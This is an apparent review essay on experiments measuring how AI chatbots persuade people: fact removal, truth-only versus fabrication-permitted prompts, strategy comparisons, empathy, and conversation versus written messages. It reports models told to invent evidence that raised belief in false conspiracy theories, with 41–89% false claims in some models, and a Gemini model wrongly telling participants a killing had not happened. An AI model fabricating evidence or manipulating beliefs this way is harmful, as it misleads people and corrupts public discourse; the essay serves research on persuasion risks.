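*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports similar ablations run before two national elections. Participants talked with an AI that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. In each country, one version of the prompt included an instruction to avoid facts and evidence.

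Barring the AI from using facts reduced its effect most clearly in the conversations supporting Poilievre. With the standard prompt, the share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.9). Without facts, it rose by 2.5 points (0.4 to 4.5). The effect fell by about two-thirds, almost the same proportion as in the conspiracy experiment.

For the other three candidates, the effect on stated vote choice did not differ significantly between the standard and no-facts prompts. Conversations supporting Carney raised his share by 8.4 points compared with conversations supporting the opposing candidate. The corresponding effects were 9.5 points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki.

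These null results are weak evidence that facts did not matter. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of the two sides' conversations in Canada, removing facts reduced the effect on Poilievre's vote share by 6.9 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 11.0. That implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the test for Carney was equally precise, it had 80% power only to detect a loss of about 5.8 points or more, which is over two-thirds of the effect for Carney. The Polish estimates were even less precise.

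Vote choice is also a coarse measure, because people can warm to a candidate without switching their vote. Costello and colleagues, who all worked on the election study too, summarize that study as showing that removing factual claims dramatically reduced persuasion in both countries. The vote choice results alone support that summary only for Poilievre.

Lin and colleagues also measured whether the AI made a candidate's existing supporters more likely to vote. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard conversation raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. The effect was 3.6 points smaller without facts, with an interval from 7.4 points smaller to 0.3 larger. It shrank by at least as much in two other Polish arms, where the conversation was less personal or less specific, so facts were not the only feature that seemed to matter for turnout.

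### Persuading people with permission to lie

None of these ablations shows whether the facts have to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief between 25 and 75, so it could rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory.

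In the first two experiments, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the third, the prompt still asked the AI to persuade but required its arguments to be accurate and truthful. Another AI system with web access checked the claims. In cells with two percentages, the first is the share of false claims when the AI argued for the theory, and the second is the share when it argued against it.

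| Model and instruction | People | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims (for; against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, could invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5%; 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, could invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8%; 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth only | 818 | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9%; 4.0% |

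The fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false, but an AI that could invent evidence was about as good at promoting them as at debunking them. Participants did not seem to notice the difference in accuracy. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale), even though the promoting AI's claims were false more than twice as often. Costello and colleagues infer that people respond to statements that look like facts because they cannot check during a conversation whether the statements are true.

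The truth-only instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. It had little effect on debunking, which is unsurprising because only 4.5% of the standard model's debunking claims were false to begin with.

The researchers recruited the truth-only sample separately, so random assignment does not guarantee that it resembled the earlier samples. Its participants were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the second experiment. Promotion lost about 5.5 points more than debunking (approximate 95% interval 1.4 to 9.5). The debunking arms are a partial check on the difference between samples, because both effects should have weakened equally if the new participants were simply harder to persuade.

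### Why the truth-only instruction worked

Part of the reduction came from the model arguing against the theory instead of for it. GPT-4o did not comply in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in the conversations where the model did not comply.

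When the model did argue for the theory, it retained 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment, which implies a rise of nearly 8 points. The instruction reduced the overall effect by 7.4 points. Roughly 3 of those points therefore came from conversations in which the model did not argue as instructed, and roughly 4 from weaker persuasion when it did. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but non-compliance appears from their figures to explain slightly less than half of it.

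The 64% may also overestimate how well truthful promotion works in general. The model was probably more likely to keep arguing for theories with some true evidence behind them, so the remaining conversations may cover easier cases.

Truthful promotion still worked to some extent, because accurate statements can support a false conclusion. The model could pick suggestive facts, leave out context or put true claims side by side to imply a connection. Psychologists call this paltering, and a safeguard that checks each statement separately would miss it.

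A fourth experiment found that the effect on belief depended on the model. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, all with permission to invent evidence. The first three raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Although GPT-5.2 had no instruction to tell the truth, only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with between 41% and 89% for the others.

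### Telling a model to fabricate

In one arm of *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, and it persuaded people by 0.73 points less (p = .157), which implies a 95% interval from about 1.7 points less to 0.3 points more. They took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive AI and not a cause of its success.

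But even in a conversation with 25 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points adds less than one false claim. The truth-only instruction cut the share of false claims in promotion from 22.8% to 5.9%, a change nearly seven times as large.

The two experiments also differ in how much true evidence the AI could use. Both sides of an ordinary policy dispute can usually cite real statistics and events, so invented ones may add little. Someone promoting a false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts to cite and more to gain from inventing evidence. The debunking results fit this explanation. Belief fell by 11 to 13 points whether 12% or 4% of the AI's claims were false, presumably because the AI could already make a strong case with true claims.

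If this is right, telling an AI to use only true claims should reduce its persuasiveness only slightly on most policy questions, but much more when the evidence contradicts its position. Neither experiment tested this prediction, because neither varied the instruction for both kinds of position.

The instruction to be truthful may also have changed how the model argued, for example by making it hedge more or argue less firmly, even in conversations that count as compliant. The model could then have persuaded fewer people for reasons unrelated to the loss of false claims. To rule this out, researchers would have to replace false claims with true ones while keeping the tone and the number of claims the same.

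## Which strategies, including empathy, work when the AI is told to use them?

Strategy comparisons give the model different strategy prompts, which are instructions on how to persuade, to test whether facts persuade better than stories, appeals to values or sympathetic listening. Removing facts from a conversation doesn't test this, because it only shows how much less persuasive the conversation is without them. In the largest strategy comparison, the prompt that asked for facts changed opinions the most, but in a later experiment that measured whether people signed a petition, a similar prompt did worst.

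### Eight instructions compared

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that had one of these eight prompts:

| Prompt | What the model had to do |
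|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and plenty of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen to them before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's core moral values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK parliament |
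| Mega | Use any of the strategies above, or none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt shifted opinion by 10.60 percentage points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. In a direct comparison, it shifted opinion 2.29 points more than the basic prompt (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt shifted opinion 1.37 points more than the basic one (0.92 to 1.81). Moral reframing and deep canvassing were both significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

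The information prompt's 0.92-point lead over the runner-up is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the eight groups were about the same size, the standard error of that difference was about 0.23 points, which gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 points.

These differences are small compared with the effect the prompts had in common. With the basic prompt, which named no strategy, the models achieved 79% of the best prompt's effect. A model with the basic prompt already uses some facts, so the comparison measures what an instruction adds to or takes away from the model's usual way of arguing. A strategy that scores below the basic prompt may still persuade many people.

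The mega prompt described all the other strategies, including the one that asked for facts, but it did worse than the information prompt. When the models could choose their own strategy, they did not reliably choose the most effective one.

### Why deep canvassing may have done badly

In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, a canvasser asks about someone's views and hears them out before making a case. The prompt changed the amount of argument as well as the amount of listening, so its poor result doesn't show that empathy is unhelpful when an AI tries to persuade people.

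Conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven, and participants could leave after the second. A model that spent a turn asking questions had one fewer turn for arguing, so someone who left early might have heard hardly any argument.

Suppose that each turn of argument shifts opinion by 1.2 points, and that being listened to adds 2 points in total. Seven turns of argument would then shift opinion by 8.4 points. Deep canvassing, with three turns of listening followed by four of argument, would shift it by 4 × 1.2 + 2 = 6.8 points, so it would look worse than plain argument even though listening helped. To avoid this, researchers could give both groups the same number of turns of argument and add turns of listening for one of them.

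The topics may also have put deep canvassing at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues covered subjects as varied as taxation, housing, transport and defence, whereas other researchers have used AI deep canvassing to reduce prejudice. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, 2026) tested it on prejudice against transgender people. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues (*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*) randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with an AI about immigration or, in a similarly structured conversation, about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect, and increased support for pro-immigration policies.

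An AI can use deep canvassing to change attitudes, at least slightly, but we can't tell from a comparison with an unrelated chat how much of the change came from listening.

### Listening in conversations between people

*Listen for a change?* tested listening separately from the persuasive message, using human canvassers. The trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The 2×2 design varied whether the canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening.

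The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Listening made people think more about what they heard and improved their impressions of the canvasser, but it did not make the conversation more persuasive than the story alone.

This is stronger evidence about listening than the deep-canvassing prompt, because canvassers told the story whether or not they also had to listen well. Participants' impressions changed, which shows that they noticed the listening, so the lack of extra persuasion was not simply due to canvassers failing to follow the instruction.

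The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. With 1,485 people, the standard error of the interaction is about 4σ/√1,485, or 0.10 standard deviations of the outcome. That gives 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.29 standard deviations, or a smaller one if the analysis adjusts for people's earlier opinions.

Another set of experiments tested a different kind of empathy, imagining oneself in someone else's position. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) describes three field experiments and a survey experiment that Kalla and Broockman (2023) ran on prejudice. Stories that only described a person's experience of discrimination reduced prejudice as much as stories that also asked listeners to imagine how they would feel in a similar situation.

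*AI out-persuades expert humans* provides weaker evidence from text conversations. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or reflective listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and they may have listened more to people who were harder to convince.

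This doesn't settle whether listening makes an AI more persuasive. People may react differently to attention from a machine, and *Listen for a change?* combined listening with a personal story, whereas chatbots often rely on facts. Feeling heard might make someone more willing to accept a fact that contradicts their view, even if a story can persuade them without it.

### Warmth without a change of argument

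No published experiment appears to vary how empathetically an AI persuader listens while keeping its arguments the same. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, had no arm that removed only empathy or rapport. The closest experiment varied the AI's friendliness.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 UK adults to judge a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Participants read an expert assessment of the project's risks, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and asked an AI assistant questions. Every version of the assistant used the same pre-written arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The 2×2 design varied whether the assistant was warm, which meant that it began by praising the question and added emojis, and whether it explained its points using the participant's work or hobbies.

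When the assistant gave no personal explanations, warmth made it 7.2 points less persuasive (p = .031), measured by how far confidence in the experts fell. The interaction between warmth and personal explanations was +11.3 points, so warmth made the assistant about 4 points more persuasive when it did give them.

The 7.2-point reduction is the effect of warmth in assistants that don't give personal explanations. Averaged over assistants with and without personal explanations, the effect of warmth is −7.2 + ½ × 11.3, or about −1.5 points. The approximate 95% interval runs from −6 to 3, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth generally helps or harms persuasion. The estimates hold people's trust in the assistant constant, but this makes little difference because neither feature changed trust significantly.

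The evidence for the 7.2-point loss is not very strong either. The warm answers were easier to read, and once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for readability and length, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people approved the budget the experts recommended.

Praise and emojis are a superficial kind of empathy, and the assistant did not draw out people's opinions before arguing. Participants rated even the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one.

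*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) isolated the effect of emotional tone by using GPT-4o to reword arguments so that their emotional impact changed but their meaning did not. The rewording mostly made no difference to how convincing people found the arguments. When it did make a difference, emotion helped more often than it hurt, particularly in political debates. People judged single texts, though, so the study doesn't show how emotional tone affects persuasion in a conversation, where the AI can respond.

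Checking whether a chatbot is empathetic can be difficult too. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared non-empathetic, standard and empathetic versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Some participants rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic, but when a language model scored 237 of the conversations, that version was significantly lower on all three dimensions of empathy. Participants' ratings alone might therefore have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the instruction had failed. The study reports that empathy benefited participants, even though they did not necessarily want a more empathetic coach. However, coaching someone to exercise is different from changing a belief they want to defend.

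Facts and empathy may also be hard to separate because a detailed answer can make someone feel heard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, when the AI was limited to short, slow replies, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them also fell, by 6.8 points, although the limits did not target empathy. An experiment on empathy would therefore have to keep the arguments, length and detail of the replies constant.

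### From changing opinions to getting signatures

Persuading someone that a cause is good doesn't necessarily make them act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

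In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also increased donations to the organization by 4.9% of the bonus participants had received, or about 8 pence per person. Participants could raise more money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversations added 2.3 clicks on average. The increase in clicks was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

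Some models in this experiment were prompted to give information about the petition's subject, and others were given one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. The information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But the effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 points.

The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies designed to turn opinions into action. About 1,000 people talked with an AI using each strategy, and about 2,000 were in the control group.

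| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid descriptions of injustice |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Encourage people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to stated intentions and then a pledge |
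| Anticipated regret | Ask the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue |
| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves |
| Mega | Use any of the strategies above, or none |

All eight strategies increased signing, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. The mega prompt had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Issue information had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. The effect of emotional activation was between those of issue information and commitment escalation. Emotional activation is meant to make participants feel for other people, while deep canvassing is meant to make them feel understood, so the two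 test empathy in different senses.

Only part of this ranking is reliable. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 50 percentage points. With 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of the difference between two strategies is at most about 2.2 points. The 7.5-point gap between the top and bottom strategies is more than three times that, but the 2.5-point gap between first and second could easily be due to chance.

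Issue information was about 4 points less effective than the average of the other seven strategies (95% interval about 0.7 to 7.3 points, using the largest possible standard error). The first experiment found almost no difference, so the evidence that issue information has no special advantage in getting signatures is stronger than the evidence that it has a disadvantage. Its effect was still large, at about four-fifths of the average.

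The results may differ because attitudes and signatures changed among different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Facts may help convince non-supporters, while supporters may need a reason to act now or just someone to ask them.

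### How much the correlations can show

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the conditions that changed attitudes the most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, from five models and three types of persuasive conversation, and the second had the eight strategies. They also compared each effect with how much participants said they had learned. The table gives the correlations, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of conditions.

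| Correlation between | First experiment, 15 conditions | Second experiment, 8 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Reported learning and effect on attitudes | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The first row provides no evidence that attitudes and signing were correlated, but it is also only weak evidence that they were not, because the intervals include strong positive correlations as well as moderate negative ones. Although thousands of people took part, each condition contributes only one point to the correlation. Recruiting more people would make each point more precise but would not add more points.

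The signing rates in the first experiment were also imprecise. About 6,400 people had a persuasive conversation, or around 430 in each of the 15 conditions, so the standard error of a signing rate could be as high as 2.4 percentage points. If the true differences between conditions were only a few points, much of the variation in signing rates would be due to chance, which pulls a correlation towards zero.

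There is better evidence that learning was related differently to attitudes than to signing. In the first experiment, the intervals for those two correlations do not overlap. They do overlap in the second, where the estimates were nearly identical but there were only eight points. Hackenburg and colleagues had planned this analysis in advance only for the second experiment.

Even a correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that learning changed people's attitudes. After the conversation, participants reported how much they had learned, and someone who has just changed their mind may conclude that they learned something. The other ratings in the second experiment have the same problem.

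### Asking people what they felt

As a manipulation check, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they had experienced the processes that the prompts aimed to produce. These processes included an emotional reaction, a concrete plan to act and a sense that they would regret doing nothing. The average ratings form a grid with the eight strategies as rows and only seven processes as columns, because the mega prompt has no process of its own.

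For each prompt, the highest rating generally went to the process it was meant to produce. For example, people who had talked with a model using implementation intentions gave especially high ratings to having a plan. This is good evidence that the prompts changed the conversations in different ways. If people who felt convinced had just rated every process higher by the same amount, the same process would still have been rated highest for every prompt.

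Feeling convinced could, however, explain the mega prompt's high ratings on nearly all of the processes. Hackenburg and colleagues see these ratings as consistent with the model combining several techniques. But the mega prompt also produced the most signatures, and participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to sign. People who had just signed may have remembered the conversation as more moving and informative, whatever techniques the AI had used.

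In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Claude was told to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21.3p, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6p.

Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven processes. The differences were largest for implementation intentions (15.0 points) and commitment escalation (12.6 points), and smaller for the strategy in Claude's instructions (10.3 points). Claude may have helped people make plans and commitments without being told to. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that Claude's ratings may be higher on every process partly because participants felt convinced in general.

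To reduce the problem, people who did not take part could read the conversations and rate the techniques without knowing who had signed or donated. Those ratings would describe what the AI did but not what the participants felt.

Even if people reported their feelings accurately, it would still be unclear which feelings led them to sign. In *Listen for a change?*, good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the conversation more persuasive.

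### What a ranking of prompts measures

Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues measure how well particular models carry out particular instructions, and how much that changes a particular outcome. A strategy may rank low because it does not persuade people or because the model uses it badly. For example, the 2025 storytelling prompt told models to share personal experiences, but a model has none and must invent them or use someone else's. A poor result for that prompt would be weak evidence of how well a true story works when a person tells it.

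The same instruction can also have different effects on different models. In the 2025 experiments, the information prompt had a significantly larger advantage with GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than with the August 2024 version. With this prompt, the March version made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. A model that is better at asking questions and remembering the answers might similarly gain more from deep canvassing.

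Small changes to a prompt's wording can also change how a model behaves. The 2025 experiments used one prompt for each strategy, so a badly written prompt could make a good strategy look weak. A larger sample would not solve this, since everyone assigned to that strategy would talk with a model given the same bad prompt. Researchers could write several prompts for each strategy and assign them at random. If prompts for the same strategy differed in persuasiveness as much as the strategies did, the ranking would mostly reflect how the prompts were written.

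The best instruction depends on whether the persuader wants to change opinions or collect signatures. A campaign that tested its chatbot only on opinions might choose the issue-information prompt. Based on the 2026 experiment, that prompt would gain about 16 extra signatures per 100 conversations, compared with about 24 for the mega prompt.

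## Does a conversation persuade more than a written message?

In the strategy experiments, the AI delivered every strategy through a conversation. A campaign could put the same facts or appeals in an email, which costs less and takes the reader less effort. In the largest comparison, conversations with an AI shifted opinions about 3 points more than short messages written by the same model, but another research team found no advantage. Even where conversation persuades more, it is hard to tell why, because a chat differs from a message in more than the back-and-forth.

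### What a conversation adds

A conversation usually contains more text than a message, so it can include more facts. It also takes more time, and people can't skim as easily when they have to reply.

In a conversation, the AI can answer each person's objections, which the writer of a message can only guess at. The person also has to put their own view into words, which might weaken or entrench it. People form beliefs about who they are talking to and what their partner wants, and these beliefs may matter more in a conversation than in a written message.

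Experiments can vary these parts separately. Hackenburg et al. and Costello et al. both shortened the AI's replies within conversations, so their results don't show how a conversation compares with a written message.

### Two teams with different answers

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the model. GPT-4o's message shifted opinion by 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o shifted it by 2.94 points more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation shifted it by 3.60 points more. Both differences were significant (p < .001), and with both models the conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as the message.

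Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different conclusion. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on how much say teachers should have over political topics in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position, or for a given side if the participant was neutral. The team randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of persuasion:

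- a generic message, with the strongest case GPT-4 could make to anyone
- a targeted message, which GPT-4 wrote using the person's background and politics
- a six-turn debate, in which GPT-4 argued directly for its position
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

One control group read a message and the other had a six-turn chat about board games. Their results did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that chatting with an AI by itself changes political opinions.

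Argyle and colleagues expected the four treatments to be increasingly persuasive in the order listed. They drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument. Having to reply should make people think harder.

The experiments did not support that prediction. The treatments generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the debate did about as well as the two messages. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and in the immigration experiment its effect was not significant.

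In the motivational interview, people explained and examined their views for six turns, but GPT-4 was instructed not to introduce new arguments. This is nearly the reverse of a written message, which presents arguments without a conversation. The interview's weak results suggest that putting one's views into words does little to change them without something new to think about, although the interview also differed from the debate in tone and purpose.

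The debate is the better test of whether interaction helps. GPT-4 knew the person's background in the debate but not when it wrote the generic message, so the fairest comparison is between the debate and the targeted message. To check that the two formats made similar arguments, the team had another model summarize each text's main argument in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across treatments, though one-sentence summaries can't show whether a debate contained more facts than a message.

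### Why the results may differ

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | UK adults | US adults |
| Models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topics | A wide range of UK political issues | Immigration; politics in the classroom |
| Conversation | 2 to 10 turns; on average 7 turns and 9 minutes | 6 turns; a few minutes at most |
| Outcome | Agreement with statements about the issue, 0 to 100 | Average of three policy questions |
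| Effect of a message | 6.1 and 6.9 points | About 2.5 to 4 points |
| Extra effect of a conversation | 2.94 and 3.60 points | None detected |

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Argyle and colleagues report that they could reliably detect differences between treatments as small as 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have noticed a 3-point advantage.

But Argyle and colleagues' written messages were also only about half as persuasive as those in the UK experiments. If a conversation multiplies the effect of a message by about 1.5, it would add only 1.2 to 2.1 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4. Their experiments could not reliably detect an increase in much of that range. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, although Argyle and colleagues' estimates do not show even a small advantage for conversation.

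Something other than the format must explain why the messages were weaker, since people read them in both sets of experiments. It could be the older model or the topics, because Americans have heard a great deal about immigration and may have had less to learn. The outcome measure may also have diluted the effect. In the immigration experiment, it averaged answers to questions about border spending, the number of immigrants and visas sponsored by businesses, and an argument about one of these might not change people's answers about the others.

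A difference between the samples makes the gap harder to explain. Argyle and colleagues aimed their arguments at opponents and neutral people, while the UK participants included many who already agreed with the AI. In the UK experiments, persuasion was stronger among people who initially disagreed (15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for everyone), so the US effects should have been larger than the UK effects, but they were smaller.

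Some explanations concern the conversations themselves. The American debates were shorter, and the prompt told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens persuade one another. Many of the UK models had instructions to supply facts or use other specific strategies. If a conversation persuades more mainly because it has room for more facts, a short debate in the style of an ordinary citizen would have little advantage over a well-written message.

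The UK comparison can't test that idea, because its conversations differed from the 200-word messages in length and time as well as in back-and-forth exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the greater immediate impact of conversation. That is fair for the two formats they tested, but the results don't show that the exchange made the difference.

### A smaller experiment in Hebrew

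*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) varied both the format and the source of the arguments in a 2×2 design. The 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods. They then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five on the messaging app Telegram. The writer or conversation partner was a person for half of them and a GPT-4 chatbot for the other half, and participants knew which.

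| Share of answers that changed | Paragraphs | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| **Chatbot** | 18.4% | 19.2% |

The main effect of live chat is 1.6 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about −3 to 7 points, and the true interval is wider because each person gave five answers. Havin and Kleinman interpret their statistical tests as evidence that the formats are equivalent, but these figures don't rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

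The outcome is also a poor measure of persuasion because it counts any changed answer, including a change away from the partner's view. People who initially disagreed with their partner often changed their answers, while those who agreed tended to keep theirs, and both tendencies were stronger in live chats. Two formats could therefore produce the same number of changes even if one moved more people towards the partner's view.

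### Why pooling studies does not settle it

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between interactive and one-shot formats.

This isn't strong evidence that format is unimportant, because no two estimates differed only in format. Five of the seven one-shot estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none of the interactive ones did. All the estimates for Claude models came from conversations, and all the estimates on health came from one-shot messages. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but on politics in the conversations and on health in the messages.

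A statistical model that includes the AI model, the format and the topic can estimate a separate effect for each, but only with extra assumptions. With these 12 estimates, this requires assuming that replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4 makes the same difference to a health message as to a political one. Hölbling and colleagues' model with all three factors explained 82% of the variation between studies, but a model that flexible can fit so few estimates well by chance.

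The meta-analysis also measured the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. If conversation made both more persuasive by the same amount, that difference would not change, and the analysis would show no effect of format.

### Conversations and fact sheets after breaking news

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* compares conversations with a plain list of facts. The researchers studied 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 1,042 who suspected one behind the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They began collecting data within a week of each event.

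Half of the participants discussed their suspicions with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with it instead. The remaining quarter read 15 fact-checked points about the shooting, with citations to news organizations.

| Fall in belief, in points | Trump shooting | Kirk shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, compared with the unrelated chat | 6.95 | 7.48 |
| Conversation, compared with the fact list | 5.60 (1.48 to 9.72) | 6.48 (3.43 to 9.52) |
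| Fact list, compared with the unrelated chat (by subtraction) | 1.35 | 1.00 |

The list therefore had less than a fifth of the conversation's effect. Uneven dropout makes the first experiment's result less certain. The conversation was still more persuasive than the list under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, but once the researchers also allowed for chance error, the interval for the difference included zero.

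The list did better on a question that its facts addressed more directly. After the Kirk shooting, the conversation raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, but by only 2.2 points compared with the list, which was not significant.

The gap in belief can't be credited to the back-and-forth alone, because the AI also argued against each person's own theory. The list gave everyone the same facts, whatever they suspected, and contained no arguments against anyone's theory.

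In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a single AI message tailored to the person had about 80% of the full dialogue's effect.

Together, these results suggest that the fact list mainly lacked an argument about the reader's own theory. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different AI models and the theories in *Just the Facts* were not about breaking news. A direct test would add a fourth group to the news experiment, in which each person receives a single message that applies the 15 facts to their suspicions.

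### What the AI did with few facts

The researchers also used the two shootings to test how an AI argues when there is little to cite. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. The researchers had a language model label the strategy of each sentence Gemini wrote, and compared the results with other AI models' earlier conversations about well-known conspiracy theories.

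The share of sentences that used facts, logic or evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower after the Trump shooting. A larger share of Gemini's sentences urged caution while much was unknown (by 7.2 points), recommended credible sources (6.2 points) and asked questions that prompted reflection (5.2 points). More was publicly known about Kirk's killer, and in that case Gemini used much the same strategies as the models in the earlier conversations, with more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories cause.

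The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points after both events. But this doesn't show that urging caution works as well as citing facts, because neither experiment randomly assigned those strategies, and the two used different versions of Gemini. The category for facts and logic also included pointing out that a theory had no evidence behind it, which an AI can do even when little is known.

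An AI can get facts wrong in a live conversation about breaking news, a risk that a checked list avoids. In the second experiment, Gemini wrongly told 34 participants that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of them were among the believers in the analysis, and excluding those seven barely changed the immediate effects.

### Designs that would isolate the exchange

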